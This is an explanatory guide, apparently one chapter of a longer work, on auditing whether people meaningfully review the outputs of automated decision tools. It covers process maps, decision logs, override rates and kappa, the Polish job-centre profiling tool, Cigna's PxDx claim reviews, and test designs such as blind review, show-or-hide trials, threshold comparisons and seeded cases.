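A list of decision points does not show which ones depend on others, but a decision requirements diagram does. *Decision Model and Notation* (2024), a standard maintained by the Object Management Group (OMG), a computer industry consortium, defines the diagram's symbols. A rectangle stands for a decision and an oval for a piece of data. Solid arrows run from each piece of data, and from each earlier decision, to the decision that uses it.

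The standard includes a worked example of a bank loan with three decision points. Software first chooses between declining the application, requesting data from a credit bureau, and going ahead without that data. If the application passes this step, the software declines it, accepts it without review, or refers it to a credit officer. The bank asks for supporting documents only after a referral, and the officer then accepts or declines the loan.

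The requirements diagram has an arrow from the software's routing decision to the officer's decision, because the officer considers the routing result along with the applicant's data and documents. An auditor can see from the arrow that the officer already has the software's result when deciding. An ordinary flowchart shows the officer's decision as a box near the end, which makes it look like a fresh judgement. The requirements diagram also shows that only the officer's decision uses the supporting documents. If the software declines an applicant whose payslips would have cleared up the problem, nobody will ask for them.

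OMG gives each decision separate fields for its maker and its owner. In the example, credit officers make the decision on referred loans, but the credit risk department owns it, meaning it defines how the officers should decide. A map with room for only one name would lose this distinction. The example's table of owners also leaves out the first routing step, where the software can decline an applicant before the bank has requested any credit bureau data. This is probably an oversight in the illustration, but in a real bank, a decision that can refuse people and has no owner would be among an auditor's most useful findings.

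The imaginary bank also aims to handle at least 90% of loans without an officer's review by the end of the year. Such a target belongs on the map because it limits how many cases the routing rules can send to a person.

The notation's fields for a decision's maker and owner are optional, so a diagram can omit both. Its arrow for authority can stand for a law, a policy document, a department or a manager, and OMG concedes that its interpretation is "necessarily vague". The officer's reasoning can also be left blank, in which case the diagram shows that the routing result reaches the officer but not how much it affects the officer's decision. A table is enough for the employer with 1,000 applications. Diagrams are worth the effort in lending and insurance, where one score often feeds several others before anything happens to the customer.

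### Checking the map against what staff do

An auditor who maps the process from manuals and interviews records how people believe it runs. The auditor can then correct the map using event logs and direct observation.

An event log is the software's record of what happened to each case. Each entry needs at least a case number, an action, a time and the account that performed the action. Sorting one case's entries by time shows its path through the process. Process mining does this for every case to find all the paths and count how many cases took each.

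One of the employer's 330 unopened applications has four entries. It arrived on 3 March at 09:14 and received a score of 72 three seconds later. At 17:31 on 28 March, its status changed to "unsuccessful" under the recruiter's account and the email went out. There is no entry for anybody opening it. The other 329 applications changed status in the same second, because a single click recorded all 330 rejections under the recruiter's name.

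Logs do not always show whether someone read an application. An "opened" entry may mean somebody clicked on the application by mistake. A missing entry may mean the recruiter read it in an exported spreadsheet, or that the software does not record viewing at all. Before relying on a log, the auditor should open a test application, wait a minute, close it and check what the log recorded.

Shadowing staff fills some of these gaps. Van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman (2019), in *Hiring Algorithms*, spent 726 hours over seven months observing how a European multinational used AI to recruit graduate trainees. They sat in on 110 meetings and 27 selection events, and learned much of what they did from the weekly meetings where recruiters went through the scores. The recruiting software's log would have shown the rejections but not the conversations that led to them.

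An employer needs days for this rather than months. The observer should watch several recruiters and include the last afternoon before a vacancy closes, when people hurry. The observer should note which column each recruiter sorts by, what she reads first and where she stops, and occasionally ask her what would happen to an application if she left it alone. People work more carefully when watched, so the auditor should compare the time spent per application during the observation with the previous month's log.

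Such checks can find mistakes even where a company has watched its process closely. At the multinational, the data team discovered several months after launch that one group of candidates had automatically advanced to the next stage, skipping the algorithm's filter, and that one recruiter had been using the wrong algorithm. One candidate in Spain who had skipped the filter received a job offer, although the same scores would later have led to rejection.

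### How authority shifts

The most direct route is a filter that removes people before the person with the formal right to decide can consider them. At the multinational, senior managers made the final hiring decision, but only among candidates who had passed the earlier stages. One sales manager wanted to hire his own intern, who had already done the job well, but could not because the intern had scored 30% on the AI assessment.

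Filters don't have to use AI. *Hidden Workers*, a 2021 report by Fuller, Raman and colleagues from Harvard Business School and Accenture, examined recruiting software. According to the trade publication Verdict, 88% of the employers in the report said such systems turned away many qualified candidates, often because of rigid rules such as rejecting anyone with a gap in employment. The figure is now old, and it is the share of employers who reported the problem, not the share of candidates wrongly rejected. But the employers had little reason to criticize their own systems.

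A threshold can settle cases even when a person carries out every rejection. The multinational drew more than 10,000 candidates a year for 100 posts. Candidates played online games, and the AI tool gave each of them a percentage for how closely they matched the company's top performers. The HR team wanted to keep a "human in the loop", so recruiters, not the software, rejected candidates. But they applied a fixed threshold that the data team had calculated from a pilot. Van den Broek and colleagues quote an HR manager telling a new colleague that everyone had to be assessed in the same way.

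Recruiters later regained some of that authority. They found that one threshold did not suit every programme, so they required at least 85% for a popular management programme in Germany and accepted less for a supply programme in Britain that attracted fewer people. They also let through some candidates who had missed by a point. The HR manager worried that this was inconsistent and asked the data team for better thresholds. A map that gave only the current number would omit this history, so the auditor should ask what values the threshold has had and who changed it.

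Ranking works like a threshold that nobody chose. The invented employer's official cut-off is 60, but the recruiter worked down the sorted list and stopped after 100 applications. The hundredth had a score of 81, so that became the effective cut-off. With half as many applicants it would have been lower, and the rejected applicant might have got an interview.

Defaults matter most when staff fall behind. Suppose the online marketplace from the previous section has 100 flagged sellers and no moderator free to review them. All 100 lose their income if the software suspends flagged accounts after 48 hours unless a moderator clears them, but none do if accounts stay open until a moderator suspends them.

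Software can also shift authority by routing cases to different queues. In OMG's loan example, routing determines whether a person sees the application. Elsewhere it may determine how carefully a person reviews a case, for example if a bank gives its officers twenty minutes per case in one queue and two minutes in another. An officer who opens a file from a queue named "high risk" also knows how the software rated the case before reading it.

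Short review times also shift authority, because people under pressure check less, as in Aghion and Tirole's model. Whoever sets a recruiter's workload therefore affects the outcomes and should appear on the map, even if they work in finance and have never seen the tool.

The settings that vendors and analysts choose are the hardest to trace because they are chosen first. At the multinational, the HR team identified 40 top-performing employees by their appraisal scores, and the algorithm then looked for candidates who resembled them. The managers who had written those appraisals helped to define a good candidate, probably without knowing it. Developers can also change their minds about whose judgement to build in. *When the Machine Meets the Expert* (van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman, 2021) describes two years spent with developers of a hiring system who set out to get experts "out the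 loop" but ended up alternating between excluding and including their knowledge. An auditor should therefore ask a vendor whose judgements, as well as which data, went into the model.

### The finished map

The table shows the completed map for the invented employer.

| | Career-gap question | Score cut-off | Closing the vacancy | Recruiter's review | Interview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 150 | 420 | 330 | 80 | 15 |
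| Formal owner | Recruiter | Recruiter | Recruiter | Recruiter | Hiring manager |
| What the system supplies | The rejection | A score and the rejection | The order of the list | A score and a short summary | A score |
| What the person sees | Nothing | A daily total of rejections | The number of applications left | The score, then the application | The application, the score and the candidate |
| If nobody acts | The rejection goes out at once | The rejection goes out overnight | The application waits, and fails when the vacancy closes | The application waits, and fails when the vacancy closes | The candidate waits for an answer |
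| Who can reverse it | An HR administrator, if the applicant complains | The recruiter, until the vacancy closes | Nobody, once the posts are full | The recruiter, until the vacancy closes | The manager, until the posts are full |
| Who set the rule | An HR administrator, who copied an old form | The vendor, whose default of 60 nobody changed | The vendor chose the sort order, and the recruiter chose where to stop | The recruiter | The manager |
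| Who settled it | The administrator | The vendor, on paper | The sort order and the recruiter's workload | The recruiter, in at least some cases | Probably the manager |

The recruiter formally owns 980 of the 995 rejections but looked at 80 of them. According to the log, she closed 50 of those 80 within twenty seconds, with the score at the top of the screen. The map cannot show whether she was following the score or quickly spotting obviously unsuitable people, so a test is needed to find out.

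Rejection counts alone are a poor guide to which rule the employer should change. The cut-off of 60 accounts for the most rejections, but abolishing it would have helped nobody. The 420 applicants would have joined the bottom of a list that the recruiter stopped reading at a score of 81, and would have been rejected when the vacancy closed. The career-gap question led to far fewer rejections but made more difference. If those 150 applicants had scored like everybody else, about 15 would have been among the 100 whose applications the recruiter opened.

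An employer that wants people to decide more of these cases could remove the question, pay for more reading time, or have the recruiter open some applications from further down the list. Lowering the cut-off would have no effect until the employer made one of these changes.

The map also needs a date, because it can become inaccurate without anyone in the organisation deciding anything. A vendor may update its model, or a popular advert may double the number of applicants and push the effective cut-off from 81 to 90. Lowenstein Sandler expects organisations to revisit their maps repeatedly as they get better at seeing what their systems do. For a high-volume process, it makes sense to repeat the counts after every recruitment round and to trace a new sample of cases whenever the counts change sharply.

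## Measuring the shift from decision logs

A process map shows where a person looks at a case, but not how often that person departs from the tool's recommendation. To measure that, an auditor needs a decision log that records what the system recommended, what the reviewer saw and did, when, and why. An auditor can easily calculate several useful figures from the log. These figures help identify places where nobody can have been checking the recommendations, but they are much less reliable as proof that somebody was.

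### What to record

Each entry should cover one case at one decision point.

| Field | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Case number, decision point, and whether a person reviewed the case | Separating human decisions from those the software made alone |
| Score, recommendation, threshold and model version at the time | Knowing what the reviewer agreed or disagreed with |
| What the screen showed, and when the recommendation appeared | Finding reviewers who formed a view before they saw it |
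| Every change to the input data, with the old and new scores | Finding staff who change the result by changing the inputs |
| When the reviewer opened the case, opened each document, and decided | Calculating review time |
| The reviewer's identity or a code for it | Comparing reviewers |
| The decision and the reason for it | Sorting real disagreements from administrative changes |
| Later events, such as an appeal, a correction or a default | Some evidence of who was right |

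The log has to keep the original score. Software that recalculates scores after an update may overwrite it, and a decision that followed the original score can then look like an override.

Requiring reviewers to fill in the reason field only when they disagree can distort the logged decisions, because the extra work discourages overrides. Asking for a reason in a random sample of agreements as well reduces the imbalance.

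An organisation should start the log some months before the tool goes live, while it can still easily record what its staff decide without the tool.

### Override rates and kappa

An invented lender's officers reviewed 10,000 loan applications in a year, with the tool's recommendation on the screen each time.

| | Officer approved | Officer declined | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool recommended approval | 6,930 | 70 | 7,000 |
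| Tool recommended decline | 150 | 2,850 | 3,000 |
| Total | 7,080 | 2,920 | 10,000 |

The override rate is the number of overrides divided by the number of recommendations that people reviewed:

220 ÷ 10,000 = 2.2%.

The lender should also calculate the override rate separately for recommended approvals and recommended declines. Officers overrode 70 of 7,000 recommended approvals, or 1%, and 150 of 3,000 recommended declines, or 5%. If all 220 overrides had been of recommended approvals, the overall rate would still be 2.2%, but officers would not have approved any loan the tool recommended declining.

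The officers and the tool agreed on 97.8% of files. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, since both approve about 70% of applicants. Cohen's kappa, a statistic named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *p*ₑ).

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement, and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if the tool and the officers kept their own approval rates but chose which applicants to approve at random. The tool approves 70% and the officers 70.8%, so *p*ₑ = 0.7 × 0.708 + 0.3 × 0.292, or 0.583. Kappa is therefore (0.978 − 0.583) ÷ (1 − 0.583), or about 0.95.

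A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. The tool and the recruiter who picked applications at random agreed on about 98% of them, which looks impressive, but their kappa is 0, so they agreed no more often than expected by chance.

Kappa cannot distinguish copying from independent agreement. An officer who always follows the tool's recommendation has a kappa of 1. Researchers normally use kappa for judges who work independently, and by a common rule of thumb, anything above 0.8 is "almost perfect" agreement. That label does not apply to these officers because they had seen the tool's answer. A vendor who offers a kappa of 0.95 as proof of the tool's quality is misusing the statistic.

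### Review time, reviewers and trend

For review time, the basic measure is a ratio:

median time spent on a file ÷ time needed to read it.

Suppose the lender's files average 1,800 words and an officer reads 240 words a minute, so reading a file takes seven and a half minutes. If the median file is open for 90 seconds, the ratio of time open to reading time is 0.2.

A ratio below 1 doesn't necessarily mean the review was inadequate, because an experienced officer can skip boilerplate. The lender should time its best officers on complete reviews and use the fastest time, perhaps three minutes, as a minimum. It can then report the share of decisions that took less. Very short times are strong evidence that nobody read the file. An officer may have left the file open while away from the desk, so a long time is only weak evidence of reading.

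Comparing override rates in quick and slow reviews proves little, because officers slow down when they have found a problem, and an override takes longer to write up.

Comparing reviewers is more informative if the lender assigns files at random. Suppose ten officers handled 1,000 files each. One made 90 overrides, another made 60, and the other eight made 70 between them, for an average rate of 2.2% that describes none of them. If all ten had the same override rate, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of √(*nr*(1 − *r*)), where *r* is the rate and *n* is the number of files per officer. That is about 4.6 overrides here, so nearly all the officers should have made between 13 and 31. The lender has to read some of the files to find out whether the two officers interfere too much or the other eight check too little.

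The last measure is the trend in overrides since launch. The lender's officers made 120 overrides in the first quarter, then 60, 28 and 12, out of 2,500 files each quarter. The rate fell from 4.8% to 0.5%. Officers may have stopped checking, or they may have learned that the tool was usually right. The vendor may also have improved the tool. To test the last explanation, the lender can run the current version on the 120 files that officers overrode in the first quarter. If it now agrees with the officers on most of them, the tool's recommendations have changed to match their judgment. If it repeats its original recommendations, the officers are probably accepting recommendations they would once have overridden.

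### What the missing disagreements prove

The lender then has the same officers judge the same 10,000 files without the recommendation. Few organisations could do this for every file, but a blind review of a sample would normally be enough.

| | Recommendation visible | Blind review |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended approvals that officers would decline | 70 | 700 |
| Recommended declines that officers would approve | 150 | 800 |
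| Disagreement | 2.2% | 15% |
| Kappa | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| Applicants approved | 7,080 | 7,100 |

The officers disagreed with the tool 1,500 times when they decided on their own and 220 times when they could see its recommendation, a drop of 1,280, or 85%.

The lender could not have seen this in its approval rate. The officers would have refused 630 of the people who got loans and approved 650 of the people who did not. These differences almost cancel out, so total approvals are only 20 lower.

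If the officers had the same information and took the same care both times, the recommendation changed the outcome of at least 1,280 files, an authority shift in nearly 13% of cases. Officers sometimes change their minds when they reread a file, but this inconsistency cannot explain the shift, because random changes would alter which files they disagreed on and leave the number at around 1,500. Extra care is a more serious alternative explanation, because officers who know they are in a test may look harder for problems.

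Officers and the tool independently reached the same answer on 8,500 files, so most of the agreement in the log would have happened anyway. The result therefore does not prove that officers accept every recommendation without reading the file.

It also does not prove that the lender's decisions got worse. If the tool was right about 900 of the 1,280 files, deferring to it prevented 900 mistakes and caused 380. The officers may also have had a good reason to defer, such as a score that drew on payment data they could not see. The lender will eventually learn how many of the 630 extra borrowers repaid, but it will learn almost nothing about the 650 people it refused, since they have no loan to repay.

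### Profiling the unemployed in Poland

Organisations rarely publish their override rates, but Poland's labour ministry published them for a tool that job centres used from 2014 to 2019. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, describe how the tool sorted unemployed people into three "profiles" using 24 questions. Software answered eight of the questions from existing records. A counsellor asked the rest in an interview and ticked answers on a list the unemployed person could not see.

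The profile determined what help people could apply for. According to HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, 2% of the unemployed were in profile I, 65% in profile II and 33% in profile III. Job centres could offer hardly any help to people in profile III, and nobody could appeal against their profile.

Counsellors could change the result, but did so in only 0.58% of cases. They had to type a justification, which took time, and they saw a highlighted warning that the system recorded every change. The ministry could inspect these changes. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, an account of the tool's downfall, reports that staff mostly lacked time to consider decisions in detail, and that they feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a change.

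The interview times support this. In December 2014 the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each question the counsellor had to ask. In 2015, 69% of interviews took four minutes or less. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska infer that counsellors skipped some of the questions.

The ministry also found that 49.3% of counsellors had changed at least one profile. This is weak evidence of independence, because a counsellor who handles enough cases will eventually override one. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people per counsellor. If every counsellor had profiled that many and changed 0.58% of the results, about 74% would have changed at least one. The real figure is lower, which suggests that a minority made most of the changes, although uneven caseloads could explain part of the gap. Such a concentration would fit AlgorithmWatch's report that practice varied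 between offices. In many areas the computer's result was final, while in others it was one part of a broader assessment.

Attributing the low rate to automation bias alone would be a mistake. *How Context Matters*, a study of oversight of the same tool, argues that earlier research concentrated on people's cognitive limitations and neglected their circumstances. It identifies four kinds of factors that shaped what staff could do, relating to policy, the organisation, professionalism and the technology. Training might help a counsellor who accepts a profile without thinking about it, but it would not help one who thinks the profile is wrong and fears her supervisor, and both leave the same log entry.

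Poland's Constitutional Court ruled against the tool in 2018 because the government had decided which data the tool could use, which parliament should have done by law. The government then abolished the tool, so override rates had little to do with its end.

### Seconds-long reviews at Cigna

The best-known dispute over review times concerns a log belonging to Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers. In March 2023, ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, and The Capitol Forum reported on a Cigna process named PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". Software checks the diagnosis on a claim against a list of those for which Cigna accepts the test or treatment. If the diagnosis is not on the list, the claim goes for sign-off to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims.

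According to internal records that the reporters saw, Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied 121,000, which at that speed would take about 40 hours. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that submitting 50 denials took ten seconds.

These figures do not include an override rate because ProPublica could not establish how many flagged claims the doctors decided to pay. The case against Cigna therefore depends heavily on review time.

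Cigna disputes the account. Cigna Healthcare (2023) described PxDx as a simple process that speeds up payment for common, relatively low-cost tests and treatments, and said the software is neither artificial intelligence nor an algorithm. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing that sets out both sides' positions, Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. It says its doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial. It also says they would overturn denials on appeal if patients supplied evidence of medical need.

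Part of this defence is reasonable. If fifty claims in a batch share a procedure and diagnosis, a doctor could check the policy once and apply the answer to all of them, and the average time per claim would be tiny. But the doctor would then be applying a rule to a group without judging any patient's case, and whoever wrote the list of accepted diagnoses would have decided the claims.

The possibility of an appeal offers weaker reassurance. ProPublica found a company document estimating that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial, so a low number of successful appeals would be poor evidence of how many denials were wrong.

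Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025) dismissed their claim for unpaid benefits but let some of them proceed with claims for breach of Cigna's duty to plan members and for unfair competition. Their insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it met this condition because its doctors used the PxDx algorithm. The judge rejected the idea that an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", because the plan's plain language did not allow it. He also considered review time relevant, noting the allegation that doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on a request could not even oversee the algorithm.

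At that stage the judge had to assume these allegations were true. The ruling is therefore useful guidance on how much legal weight a nominal human decision carries, but it does not establish how long Cigna's doctors actually took.

Three of the six patients could not pursue the claims about PxDx. Cigna's medical officer stated that every PxDx denial comes with a separate letter, and that there were no such letters on file for these three. The patients had no evidence to the contrary.

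A fourth patient has since left the case under the *Stipulation of Dismissal of Plaintiff Abdulhussein Abbas* (2026), leaving two. According to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed in August, Cigna has handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The two remaining patients want to represent everyone whose claims Cigna denied in this way. Under the proposed timetable, both sides would argue until March 2027 about whether they can. An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

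### Case mix, unseen cases and disguised overrides

An override rate can change because the mix of files has changed, even if officers review them the same way. Suppose the lender's officers override 1% of clear-cut files and 10% of borderline ones. When borderline files make up 40% of the total, the overall rate is 4.6%. If an advertising campaign then brings in many applicants with excellent credit, and the borderline share falls to 10%, the overall rate drops to 1.9%, although the rate for each type of file is the same as before. The lender can account for this by calculating the rate separately for each band of scores, or by giving each band the same weight in every period. The same precaution applies when it compares two officers who work on different queues.

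The log may also leave out most of the people affected. Suppose the lender received 40,000 applications in all, and the software settled 30,000 of them alone. The officers' 10,000 reviews then cover 25% of applicants. A manager who counted the other 30,000 as agreements would report an override rate of 0.55%, and one who ignored them would report 2.2%. Readers could not tell from either figure that three-quarters of applicants had no reviewer. The lender should publish the coverage figure next to the override rate, and separate automatic approvals from automatic refusals. AIS Health's *Facing Lawsuit, Cigna Defends Claims-Review Algorithm* quotes Cigna as saying that it automatically pays the "vast majority" of claims that go through PxDx. Patients have little reason to object to automatic payments, but they would object if the software refused most claims on its own.

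Staff can also override a system without the log recording an override. The Polish tool's list of 22 obstacles to finding work did not include homelessness. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska interviewed a counsellor who ticked "too much competition" if she thought a homeless client's main problem was having no address, and "lack of job-seeking skills" if she thought it was hygiene. Some counsellors made sure homeless people ended up in profile III whatever their score. Counsellors also had to decide whether a client who would commute three hours a day for good pay was "ready" to commute.

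All these choices could change the score, but few would appear in the log as changes to a profile. The 0.58% therefore understates counsellors' influence. Because a counsellor had supplied most of the answers that the tool scored, the other 99.42% of cases cannot be counted as the tool's decisions. This hardly helped the unemployed, who could not see what the counsellor had ticked.

A loan officer can do the same thing by editing an applicant's income until the tool recommends approval. Suppose the lender's log contains 180 files on which an officer changed the data and the recommendation then switched from decline to approve. The log counts these as agreements, but if all of them were disguised overrides, officers departed from the tool 400 times in total, or in 4% of cases. Some officers will have been correcting typing errors, so an auditor should compare a sample of the edits with the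 payslips. Many new scores just above the threshold would suggest disguised overrides.

The opposite error is also common. An officer may decline a recommended applicant because an identity check failed or the applicant withdrew, without disagreeing with the tool's assessment. The log needs separate codes for these cases. Credit regulators also use their own override categories, which gives lenders another reason to keep these codes.

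### Override targets

An organisation with a low override rate may be tempted to set a minimum rate, more so because Colorado's rules count decisions against the tool's advice in an employer's favour.

If the lender told its officers to override at least 5% of recommendations, they would need 500 overrides on 10,000 files, 280 more than they made. They could find these by reading files closely and catching the tool's mistakes, but it is much easier to reverse recommendations on the smallest loans or on applications that scored within a point of the threshold, where either decision is defensible. The officers would meet the target, but most of the 1,280 missing disagreements would remain. Some officers would meet it by refusing people they would otherwise have approved.

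Polish job centres responded similarly to a different target. Offices that got more people into work received extra money, which they could pay out as staff bonuses. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska quote a manager who told employees to give training to motivated people from profile I because they were likely to find jobs anyway. The manager described this as having to "pick raisins". The law allowed training for profile I only in exceptional cases. This is only an analogy, since the target was for employment rather than overrides, but loan officers with an override quota would have the same incentive to choose easy cases.

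Speed targets, by contrast, discourage reviewers from taking time over a case. ProPublica reports that Cigna's medical directors received a monthly scorecard showing how quickly they had cleared PxDx cases. A doctor who stops to open a patient's file will look worse on such a scorecard, whatever the company's policy on careful review.

A low override rate is more useful as a reason to investigate than as a number to raise directly. The lender could respond to its 2.2% rate by reading a random sample of agreements, particularly those that took less than three minutes. If it has already set an override quota, the dates and scores in the log should show whether staff are gaming it. Genuine disagreements occur throughout the month and include some large loans and some scores far from the threshold. Officers filling a quota tend to override in the last few days of the month, on small loans, and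 paste the same sentence into the reason field.

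## Testing whether the recommendation changed the decision

A decision log cannot show what a person would have decided without the recommendation, because nobody made that decision. In the hypothetical lender's log, officers approved 5% of the applicants the tool recommended declining, but they might also have approved 5% of them without the recommendation.

A log of how often decisions match recommendations can overstate how much the recommendations changed those decisions. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) examines a court in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides after an arrest whether to release the person on a signed promise to return or to require cash bail. When the judge saw a recommendation from a risk-scoring tool, the decision matched it 75.5% of the time. In other cases, staff calculated the recommendation but didn't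 show it to the judge, and the decision still matched it 69.9% of the time. Seeing the recommendation therefore raised the match rate by only 5.6 percentage points.

To test for an effect, an auditor can have people judge old cases without seeing the recommendation, hide the recommendation on some live cases, compare cases on either side of a threshold, or plant wrong recommendations and see whether reviewers catch them.

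### Blind review

In a blind review, people judge cases without seeing the system's output. The auditor draws a random sample of files that officers have already decided, restores each file to its state on the day of the decision, and gives it to an officer who has not handled it.

Even with the score removed, a reviewer may be able to infer it from a queue named "high risk", a proposed interest rate or a colleague's note. The auditor should ask reviewers afterwards whether they could tell what the tool had recommended, and how. Reviewers also need all the other information the first officer had. If that officer phoned the applicant and the reviewer has no record of the call, the call may explain any difference between their decisions.

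In the lender's blind review, officers would have approved 800 of the 3,000 recommended declines, or 26.7%, compared with the 5% they approved when they could see the recommendation. They may have been more careful because they knew it was a test, and more generous because no money was at stake. The lender can deal with both problems by showing the recommendation on a random half of the sample. All the reviewers then know they are in a test, and only the recommendation differs.

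At fifteen minutes a file, a sample of 600 takes 150 hours, or about four weeks of one officer's time. The test is easy to justify ethically because it doesn't change any applicant's outcome while it runs. But it may reveal that the lender wrongly refused somebody, so the lender should decide in advance whether to reopen such files.

### Showing the recommendation on some cases and hiding it on others

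In a show-or-hide trial, the software calculates and stores a recommendation for every live case, and a random draw determines whether the officer sees it. Officers must not be able to influence the draw or choose their cases after it.

Suppose the lender runs the trial on 600 recommended declines. Officers approve 15 (5%) of the 300 applications where they see the recommendation and 80 (26.7%) of the 300 where they do not. The difference is 21.7 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 16 to 27. The officers are deciding real loan applications in both groups, so artificial test conditions cannot explain the gap.

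An effect this large is easy to detect. If officers approved 7% with the recommendation hidden instead of 26.7%, the lender would need about 2,200 files in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

The Dane County figures come from a trial of this kind, described in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020). Court staff calculated the score in every case but gave it to the judge only if the case number was even. A clerk assigned the numbers in sequence and nobody else knew which came next, so prosecutors could not steer a case into either group. In the first year's 1,891 cases, the judge released 705 of 943 people (about 75%) without cash bail when the score was hidden and 705 of 948 (about 74%) when it was visible. The recommendation had still changed some decisions, but it made about as many harsher as it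 made more lenient, as at the lender.

Officers who see the recommendation on half their files may come to treat the other half differently, because they learn what the tool tends to recommend or lose practice at judging alone. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 trials, of which only 51 dealt with changes in behaviour over time. In one of the paper's models, reliance grows with the share of past files on which the recommendation appeared. Suppose that seeing a recommendation raises agreement by 10 points at first, and by another 12 once officers have seen one on every file for months. Under this model, a trial that shows it on half the files would pick up half of that growth and measure an effect of 16 points instead of 22.

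Wang and Baiocchi suggest randomising officers' schedules instead. Some officers always see the recommendation, some never do, and others start or stop seeing it at different times. Comparing new users with officers who have never used the tool gives its immediate effect, and comparing long-term users with new users shows the effect of habit. Comparing officers who have just lost the tool with those who never had it shows whether using it has eroded their skill. The design needs many people. Over five periods it has ten schedules, so each of the lender's ten officers would have a different one, and nobody could separate the effect of a schedule from the effect of the officer following it. A lender this small should randomise by file, though the result will be too low if reliance grows with use.

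Randomly withholding the recommendation is ethically difficult because it may determine whether someone gets a loan. It is defensible if nobody knows whether the recommendation helps and officers can do the job competently without it. It would be wrong to hide a warning of identity theft, or a hospital alert about a dangerous drug combination. The lender should tell applicants in its general notice that it varies what officers see. It should also decide beforehand how large a difference in outcomes would make it stop the test.

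### Comparing cases on either side of a threshold

Suppose the lender's tool recommends approval at a score of 620 or more. Applicants who score 619 and 620 are nearly the same, but the tool recommends declining the one at 619 and approving the one at 620. If officers treat them very differently, the recommendation is a likely cause.

| Approval rate | Score 615–619 | Score 620–624 | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|
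| Recommendation visible | 12% | 97% | 85 points |
| Blind review | 64% | 70% | 6 points |

The small jump in the blind review reflects the slightly better applicants above the threshold. Subtracting it from the 85-point jump in the log leaves 79 points for the recommendation, which cut approvals by 52 points just below the threshold and raised them by 27 just above it. The log alone would not have shown whether officers had become stricter below the threshold or more lenient above it.

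An analyst can run the comparison on an existing log in a day or two, without changing how the lender treats anyone. But the comparison is reliable only if nothing else that affects approval changes at 620. If the lender also demands extra documents below that score, some of the jump may come from that requirement. The comparison also requires that no one can move an application across the threshold, as officers could by editing an applicant's income. The result applies only near the threshold and is weak evidence about an applicant with a score of 450.

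Kentucky's bail system shows how a simple threshold comparison can go wrong. The state's tool scored each defendant in points, but pretrial officers told the judge by phone only whether the risk was low, moderate or high (14 points or more). In June 2011 a new law added a recommendation against money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. Judges could override it by giving a brief reason such as "flight risk".

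Comparing defendants who scored 13 points with those who scored 14 would not isolate the effect of the recommendation, because the risk label also changes from moderate to high at 14, and judges could hear that label before the law introduced the recommendation. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) therefore used about 131,000 cases to measure how much the jump in judges' decisions at 14 changed once the recommendation began. Decisions not to require money bail rose by around 40% for defendants just below 14 points.

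Even this estimate could be too high, because the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some had previously ignored. To correct for that, Albright used the cut-off between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. The jump there suggested that judges had already been using the levels in about 80% of cases. After this correction, the recommendation alone raised lenient decisions by 30–40% among defendants near the threshold.

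Albright's data end in 2013, and the effect of Kentucky's reform later faded. The Intercept (2020) reports that a 2018 study by the law professor Megan Stevenson found that releases without bail rose by 13 percentage points in the first months. By the start of 2016, more than half of that increase had disappeared. Stevenson said judges "were going back to their prior ways". At the lender, by contrast, overrides fell after launch. An organisation that tests the effect only once, soon after launch, will miss later changes in either direction, so it should repeat the test, perhaps every year.

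### Seeded cases

A seeded case is a test case with a known wrong recommendation, which the auditor places in the review queue to see whether anyone catches the error. The applicant should be fictional. The auditor writes a file whose documents clearly support one answer, confirms that answer with experienced officers who have not seen the recommendation, and then attaches the opposite recommendation. Some seeded cases should include a recommendation to approve a bad applicant and others a recommendation to decline a good one, because officers may watch for one kind of error and miss the other.

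Over three months, the lender plants 100 cases containing errors the auditor invented, and its officers catch 38. The 95% interval for the catch rate runs from about 29% to 48%, so the officers probably miss more than half of errors like these. They may miss a different share of the tool's real errors, which may be subtler or more obvious.

The lender should also give the 100 files to other officers without any recommendation. If they get 90 right, the wrong recommendations probably caused most of the misses. If they get only 40 right, the files were too hard and the test shows little about the recommendation.

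A hundred cases are too few to rank individual officers. With ten cases each and an average of 3.8 caught, chance alone could easily explain why one officer caught two and another caught six. Managers should tell staff that test cases exist without identifying them, and should not discipline anyone based on such small numbers.

Seeded cases must not affect real people. The software has to block any credit check, letter or payment that a decision would normally trigger, and leave the fictional applicants out of the lender's statistics. Seeded cases also take up reviewers' time, so the auditor should add only a few to a queue where real applicants are waiting. In some work, even a few seeded cases are unacceptable. A fake report of child abuse could delay the response to a real one, so a child protection agency should run the test as a separate exercise.

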